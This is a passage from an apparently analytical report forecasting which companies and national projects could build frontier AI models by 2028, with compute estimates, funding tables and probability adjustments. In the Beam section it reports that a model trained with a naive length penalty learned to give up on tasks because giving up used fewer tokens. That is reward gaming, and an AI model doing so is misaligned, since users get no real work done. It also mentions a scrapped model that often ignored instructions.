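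Longer forecasts of the same kind are much less certain. In January 2026, Good Judgment Open users gave Google a 41% chance of being first in November 2026, OpenAI 20% and Anthropic 13%. That forecast isn't scored here. FutureSearch puts the median lead at about seven weeks. These markets are a poor guide to entry because a company can enter the frontier without being first, as most of the successful start-ups have.

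### The open-model gap that was due to close

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) makes the most precise forecast. Jamie Dborin is a founder of Doubleword, a company that runs models for customers. For each month, he took the best open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis index and found how much earlier the best closed model had reached that score. The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December 2026, about six months after he wrote.

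The forecast almost certainly failed. In October, the best open-weight model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46, while the leading model scored 58. An open-weight model would have had to gain 12 points in less than two months to catch up, even if the leading model's score had not risen. FutureSearch also notes that no open-weight model had ever led a broad composite index outright.

Dborin didn't believe his own headline. When he repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap stayed almost flat at just under five months. The gap on coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most other tests it had grown slightly. The index weights coding and agent tasks heavily, so the decline it showed mostly reflected progress in one field. His five-month average is also closer than the trend line to the four months that Epoch AI measured for early 2026.

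The line also had a more basic problem, because a gap that shrank by the same amount every month would pass zero and soon put open-weight models months ahead. Nothing in how followers work suggests that would happen, since copying and distillation both need a leader. A gap falling towards a minimum of a few months can look like a straight line for a while.

### Do the errors run one way?

The errors lean towards expecting too much too soon:

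| Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier: leading developers publish less | They did | None |
| Altman: $10 million isn't enough to compete | No counterexample | None |
| GovAI: 32–64 models above 10^25 by the end of 2025 | At least 36 | None |
| Metaculus: frontier Chinese model before 2027 | Resolved "Yes" by December 2024 | None |
| State of AI Report: Chinese lab tops a major leaderboard | Kimi K3, on one task board | None, if scored generously |
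| Manifold: Thinking Machines releases a model in 2026 | It did | None |
| Rahman and colleagues: 10^26 FLOP in 2024 | February 2025 | Too early |
| Epoch AI: about 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2026 | 3 known | Probably too many |
| Musk: Grok-3 by December 2024 | February 2025 | Too early |
| Musk: Grok 5 by the end of 2025 | Unreleased in November 2026 | Too early |
| Baker: SSI model in August 2026 | None by October | Too early |
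| Dborin: no open-model gap by 3 December 2026 | 12 points behind in October | Too early |
| Lee: only large companies can continue | DeepSeek and others did | Too pessimistic |

These forecasts aren't a fair sample. People remember striking predictions, and a forecast with a precise date is easier to prove wrong than a vague one. Several forecasts also depend on each other. xAI's delay with Grok-3 made both Musk and Rahman and colleagues wrong, because no other model with a published estimate passed 10^26 FLOP sooner.

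Lee underrated fast followers, and the Manifold traders seem to have done the same before R1. But Metaculus forecasters and the State of AI Report expected Chinese companies to do well and were broadly right. The most pessimistic claims about newcomers came from people who stood to gain from making them, since Lee was defending his decision to stop and Anthropic was asking investors for money. Musk was also raising money, but he was too optimistic because he was promoting a newcomer.

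Confusing lag with entry is more common. Dborin's trend line tracks the best open-weight model each month, so the gap can shrink without any new organisation entering. Counts of large models can also rise without a new entrant, and Manifold's definition of a new lab includes companies that have trained models for years. Reading that market's 90% as the chance that a recently founded start-up would reach the frontier would be far too optimistic.

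There is too little evidence to tell whether forecasters overrate national projects. The politicians who promote them are hopeful, but statements such as Henna Virkkunen's that Europe "can match the best" include no date or test. The South Korean government's target of 95% of the leading models' performance is the most useful exception, because others can check it.

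## Which organisations could enter next

Meituan, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI and Microsoft are the most likely to build their first frontier-scale model by the end of 2028. Meituan may already have done so with LongCat-2.5. Each of the other three probably has less than an even chance, and most European and Gulf projects have a much smaller chance.

### What an entrant needs

The histories of earlier entrants suggest five requirements:

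- Chips and power that it already owns or rents. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, or about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s.
- Enough money for several large models, including some that fail. At the $150 million a month that Reflection pays for its main cluster, two years of computing cost $3.6 billion before salaries.
- A team that has trained a large model before. The best evidence of this is a released model.
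- A reason to keep paying while better models are on sale.
- Freedom to buy advanced chips and, ideally, to use the leaders' models.

Start-ups usually lack the money to train a frontier-scale model, while large companies tend to lack the motive. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, thinks that guaranteed computing power over several years has replaced capital as the scarcest input. It counts more than 40 new research-led start-ups that have raised $40 billion in total. The average is about $1 billion each, which is less than the hardware for one frontier-scale run costs. Although the firm has invested in several of these companies and so has a reason to be optimistic, it too expects most of them to fall short of the frontier.

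The three best-known start-ups without a frontier model have more than the average:

| Start-up | Start | Money raised | Chips | Large models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | $7–8 billion | Google's so far, Nvidia's to come | None |
| Reflection AI | Early 2024 (frontier plan: October 2025) | About $4.7 billion | At least 10,500 GB300s | Beam (October 2026) |
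| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | At least $2 billion | Nvidia's | Inkling (July 2026), Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) |

### Reflection AI

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind in early 2024 and founded Reflection to build coding agents. They turned to building a frontier model later. Turing Post quotes Antonoglou as saying that reinforcement learning needs an extremely powerful base model and that Meta's Llama 4 wasn't strong enough. Reflection AI's *Building Frontier Open Intelligence Accessible to All* announced the frontier model plan and $2 billion in funding in October 2025. That is the fairest starting date for the project, and Reflection released Beam a year later.

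Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026) reports that Beam has 23 billion active parameters and that Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (2.3 × 10^10) × (2.38 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is the same as DeepSeek-V3's total from almost two years earlier. But Reflection then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with 10,500 GB300s. At 40% of peak speed, that stage would have taken

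10,500 × (2.4 × 10^6 seconds) × 10^15 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Chips usually run less efficiently in reinforcement learning, because much of the time goes to generating answers. Even if the chips ran at 10% of peak speed, this stage would have used about twice as much compute as pretraining.

Reflection also tried to make Beam cheap to run by penalising it for long answers. In *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026), Antonoglou says that a model trained with a naive penalty learns not to solve the task, because giving up takes fewer tokens. His solution was to do much more reinforcement learning, until the model learned to be both correct and brief.

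Beam is still well behind the leaders. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that it scored 80.1 on a test of command-line work, compared with 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 90.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On a harder coding test, it was about 30 points behind the DeepSeek model. FutureSearch reports an Artificial Analysis score of 30 for Beam, apparently on version 4.3 of the index, on which Mistral Large 4 scored 38 and Xiaomi's April model scored 26. That puts Beam roughly seven to 11 months behind the leaders, so it fails the six-month test.

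Reflection has already started training its next model, which could be much better than Beam. The company says Beam's scores were still rising when reinforcement learning ended. The 10,500 chips it used for Beam could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 110 days.

Reflection's funding is a bigger worry. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection will pay SpaceX $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, which comes to $6.3 billion. The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026) reports a second contract worth more than $1 billion. Together, the contracts cost about $2.6 billion more than Reflection has raised. Either side can end the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice, which protects Reflection if it runs short of money but also lets SpaceX, a competitor, take back the chips.

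### Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025. Its first large model is described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), which gives 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.1 × 10^10) × (4.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Thinking Machines therefore passed the fixed compute test 17 months after its founding, the same time xAI took with Grok-2. The company didn't claim to have matched the leaders, and said Inkling wasn't the strongest model available.

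Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small in November. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* quotes the company as saying it scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, far above its earlier models. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* gives the first Inkling 41, so the 31 must come from a newer and harder version of the index. Mistral Large 4 scored 38 on version 4.3 but 26 on version 5.0. If the 31 also comes from version 5.0, Inkling 2 Small is five points ahead of Large 4. Kimi K3 was six points ahead of Large 4 on the older version, so Inkling 2 Small would be roughly as good as K3. The leaders had reached K3's level by early March, which would put the new model about eight months behind them. This loose comparison suggests Thinking Machines is closer to passing than Reflection is.

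The name also implies that a larger Inkling 2 will follow. If that model passes in the first half of 2027, the entry time will be 23 to 28 months.

Thinking Machines may have less reason than Reflection to spend whatever it takes to match the best models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) says the company is currently focusing on models that customers can adapt, rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic. A model about as capable as the best ones from eight months earlier may serve those customers well enough.

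### Safe Superintelligence and new training methods

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has more money than Reflection or Thinking Machines but no public model, 30 months after Ilya Sutskever and his co-founders announced the company. Nvidia bought a large stake in July 2026, and SSI expects the investment to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) puts SSI's total funding at $7 billion, but the reported $5 billion from Nvidia and the $3 billion SSI had raised before add up to $8 billion.

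Sutskever thinks the usual method of training ever larger language models on more data is giving diminishing returns. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that he considers today's models poor at applying what they have learned to new situations and wants to find a way of learning closer to the human brain's. SSI had mainly used Google's chips until the Nvidia deal. If the new machines arrive by July 2027 and a large model then takes seven months, SSI would release it in early 2028, about 44 months after the company was founded.

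SSI might also release nothing. It planned to go straight to a safe superintelligence without selling anything first, and outsiders can't test a model that stays inside the company.

Many of the newer start-ups are also trying different methods. On Radical Ventures' list, World Labs and AMI want to train models on video and sensor data to learn how the physical world changes, Ineffable Intelligence relies on trial and error in simulators, and Inception Labs' models generate whole blocks of text at once instead of one token at a time. Any of these start-ups might become important without producing a general-purpose model that can draft a contract and write software. Most of them shouldn't be counted as attempting to enter until they try to build one.

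### Large technology companies

Microsoft and Amazon meet more of the requirements than any start-up, and both have been trying to enter for years. Microsoft is the more likely of the two to enter next because its revised contract with OpenAI leaves it free to compete. In June 2026 it described a reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, and said that the model's pretraining used no text generated by other language models (Microsoft AI, 2026). Microsoft therefore isn't relying on distillation at that stage, although this doesn't show how close the model is to the frontier. Amazon has a large investment in Anthropic, which gives it an easier way to offer customers a leading model than training its own.

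Nvidia could probably enter soon if it wanted to. It makes the chips, has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and publishes its own open-weight models, called Nemotron. Transformer quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as arguing in July that free AI should be good for chips and data centres. This would be a sound commercial reason to give away a frontier model, but Nvidia would then be competing with its biggest customers. So far it has preferred to invest in start-ups, including $800 million in Reflection. FutureSearch cites a Financial Times report from October that Nvidia was in talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it outright. A purchase would solve Reflection's money problem.

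Apple has the money but has shown little interest in owning a frontier model. It trains mostly small models for its own devices, and in January 2026 it agreed to base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini. If Apple decided to train a frontier model, it would be starting almost from scratch, because it would need to hire many more researchers and obtain a large training cluster.

### Chinese companies

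Chinese firms with a profitable main business are better placed than new Chinese start-ups. According to *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word* (Gordon, 2026), China has less venture capital than the United States, and many global investors avoid its start-ups. Meituan and Xiaomi didn't need those investors. Tencent, which owns the WeChat messaging service, is the largest remaining candidate, but its capital spending in 2025 was $11.6 billion, about an eighth of Alphabet's.

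Tencent already has the staff, and by July its models were among the ten most used on OpenRouter. Its start date would be hard to determine, since it has worked on AI for years. Among the telecoms and hardware firms, China Telecom trained a 115-billion-parameter model on Chinese chips in 2024, and Huawei passed 10^25 FLOP in 2025. Huawei has the unusual advantage of making its own chips, but using them itself leaves fewer to sell to DeepSeek or Alibaba.

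Electricity shouldn't hold back any of the Chinese organisations, which are more likely to run short of chips. Goldman Sachs, which Gordon cites, expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare power capacity by 2030, roughly three times the projected needs of all the world's data centres.

### The Gulf, Europe and their allies

The Gulf states have money and can now get chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. That is more than twice as many as a 10^26 run needs, though both companies also want to rent computing power to others. The Gulf states lack a team that has come near the frontier since Falcon 180B, and they need American permission for every large purchase. The UAE has also agreed to host American data centres, which gives it a good reason not to compete with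 the companies it hosts.

European governments want independence from the United States and can buy Nvidia's chips, but they have spread the money and machines for their public projects among many users. Leicht thinks Europe lacks the two assets that matter most: a frontier laboratory and enough compute to train a frontier model. Mistral could still return to the frontier, which would count as a restart. South Korea's remaining teams look stronger than EUROPA because their government has set a clear performance target and removes teams that fall behind.

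Some allied countries may end up hosting someone else's model. FutureSearch reports that Reflection has agreed to work with the South Korean retailer Shinsegae on a 250-megawatt data centre. The agreement is only a memorandum and doesn't state a price.

### Banks, carmakers, retailers and defence firms

Companies outside the technology industry could pay for an attempt but would probably gain little from it. The hardware for a frontier-scale run would cost $1.3 billion. At the price Gordon gives for Kimi K3, $15 per million output tokens, a bank could instead spend that money on about 87 trillion tokens. These would last about three and a half years if 100,000 employees each used a million tokens every working day.

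Many firms already buy or adapt models. Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase says it halved its AI spending by moving more staff to Kimi and to Z.ai's models. JPMorgan reportedly took part in Reflection's March 2026 funding round, which would give it a stake in a developer without it having to become one.

Security used to be the best argument for pretraining a model, but a defence contractor can now adapt an American one on its own machines for a tiny fraction of the cost. Contractors can't send secret documents to an outside service, and the US Congress is investigating companies that use Chinese models. But Beam's licence lets anyone run and modify it, and Meta released the weights of a larger model, Muse Spark Open, the day before.

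### What could make entry easier or harder

American policy matters most for Chinese entrants. In July, Congress was considering two measures for its annual defence bill. The Remote Access Security Act would stop Chinese companies from renting American chips through the cloud, and the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to verify their location, which would make smuggling harder. If both worked as intended, a new company like Moonshot would have to train on Chinese chips. That would delay most firms by years, because Huawei can't yet supply enough chips.

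The Trump administration was also considering sanctions on companies that distil American models. Transformer points out that a trade blacklist would discourage American firms from using Moonshot's models, and Moonshot might lose enough business to stop distilling. Sanctions could also hurt American start-ups. Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the last phase of Inkling's training, and legal risk from using such data would slow its work.

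Policy has become friendlier to American developers of open-weight models. FutureSearch reports that in August the White House exempted them from security reviews before release.

When leaders keep their best models from the public, real progress becomes harder for entrants because they can't distil a model they can't use. But the capability test becomes easier to pass, because it compares entrants with published models. OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it often ignored instructions, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. The effect on entrants was brief, because by mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi describes in his newsletter *AI #195* as level with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on the ECI.

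If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance each year, the hardware for a 10^26 FLOP training run will cost about $590 million in two years, down from $1.3 billion now. But the leading runs may be 25 times larger by then, so a run of that size may no longer be enough for a new entrant to reach the frontier.

A new training method could help an outsider more, especially if it needed much less compute. SSI could keep such a method secret for a while, but once others understood it, the leaders could apply it on far larger clusters within a few months.

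The greatest threat to entrants is that AI systems speed up the leaders' research. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total. Suppose this doubled the leaders' progress from 15 to 30 ECI points a year. An entrant that needed 24 months, and could finish six months behind the leaders, would have to build a model 45 points better than the best one available when it started, instead of 22 or 23. Entrants can use coding agents too, but few could afford to run them on that scale.

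### The chances of Reflection AI and EUROPA

The base rate gives a starting point for estimating whether any candidate will pass the six-month test by October 2028. Two contrasting candidates are Reflection, a start-up with its own large model, and EUROPA, the EU's public consortium, which is still preparing to train.

By then Reflection will have been trying for 36 months and EUROPA for 28, so the survival estimates are 30% and 17%. Neither figure needs correcting for the months already past, because no earlier attempt succeeded or gave up before month 15. The table converts each chance into odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), multiplies the odds by a factor for each difference, and converts the result back into a chance.

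| Step | Reflection AI | EUROPA |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 17% |
| Base rate as odds | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Type of organisation | × 1.2 | × 0.5 |
| Chips and models so far | × 2 | × 0.3 |
| Funding | × 0.8 | × 1 |
| Costlier frontier, and failures missing from the count | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Adjusted odds | 0.41 | 0.015 |
| Adjusted chance | 29% | 1.5% |

Only the factor of 1.2 comes from data. Four of the 12 start-ups succeeded within 36 months, which gives odds of 0.5 instead of 0.43, about 1.2 times as high. The other factors are judgements. Reflection gets a factor of 2 because it has a large model and enough chips for a much bigger one, and a factor of 0.8 because its contracts cost more than it has raised. EUROPA gets 0.5 because no state-run project has yet succeeded, and 0.3 because its whole prize amounts to about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of what an entrant is likely to need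 in 2027.

Reflection's adjustments happen to cancel out. Reflection's chance would fall to 17% if having Beam and its cluster were no advantage, and rise to 45% if they were worth a factor of 4. No reasonable change makes EUROPA likely to succeed unless it gets several times more compute.

FutureSearch is less optimistic about Reflection. It gives the company an 11% chance of having the best open-weight model at any time before 2028, and doesn't expect it to reach the overall top five until 2031. Both are harder to achieve than being six months late, so these forecasts don't necessarily conflict with a 29% chance of that.

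### Will the field narrow or widen?

The first reason to expect fewer competitors is money. OpenAI's operating loss, including share-based pay, was $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $4 billion a month. All the money Reflection has raised would cover losses at that rate for about five weeks. Leicht doubts that there is a business case for being second-best, and Transformer raises the concern that a temporary lead in compute could become permanent if AI systems begin to improve themselves. In Radical Ventures' middle scenario for the new start-ups, a larger company takes over their staff and technology, as happened to several of the companies that gave up in 2024.

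People who expect more entrants can point out that such warnings have often been wrong. Gordon writes that many observers, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, thought a Chinese model as good as Kimi K3 was at least six months away. Investors are also putting more money into new laboratories than ever before, and SpaceX now rents out the kind of cluster that xAI once had to build.

The two sides are partly talking about different things, since the number of companies competing for first place could shrink while more companies come within six months of the leader. That seems the most likely outcome up to 2028, with perhaps two to four new entrants worldwide. After 2028, a narrower field looks more likely if automated research speeds up the leaders, but there is little evidence yet on how much it will.

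The entry times below are rough judgements. They run from each organisation's starting date and apply only if it succeeds, which most won't.

| Group | Strongest asset | Missing input | Entry time if successful (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, Reflection AI | Recent large models | Secure long-term funding | 24–42 |
| SSI and others with new methods | Well-known researchers | A method proven at scale | 36–72 |
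| Microsoft, Amazon | Chips and customers | A strong need for their own model | 40–60 |
| Nvidia, Apple | Money | A decision to compete | 18–36 from that decision |
| Chinese consumer, telecoms and hardware firms | Income from other business | Advanced chips | 30–48 |
| Gulf state-backed groups | Money and power | An experienced frontier team | 30–60 from a new start |
| European and allied public projects | Political support | Concentrated compute, quick decisions | 48 or more |
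| Banks, carmakers, retailers, defence firms | Money and specialist data | A reason to build | 36 or more, but few will try |
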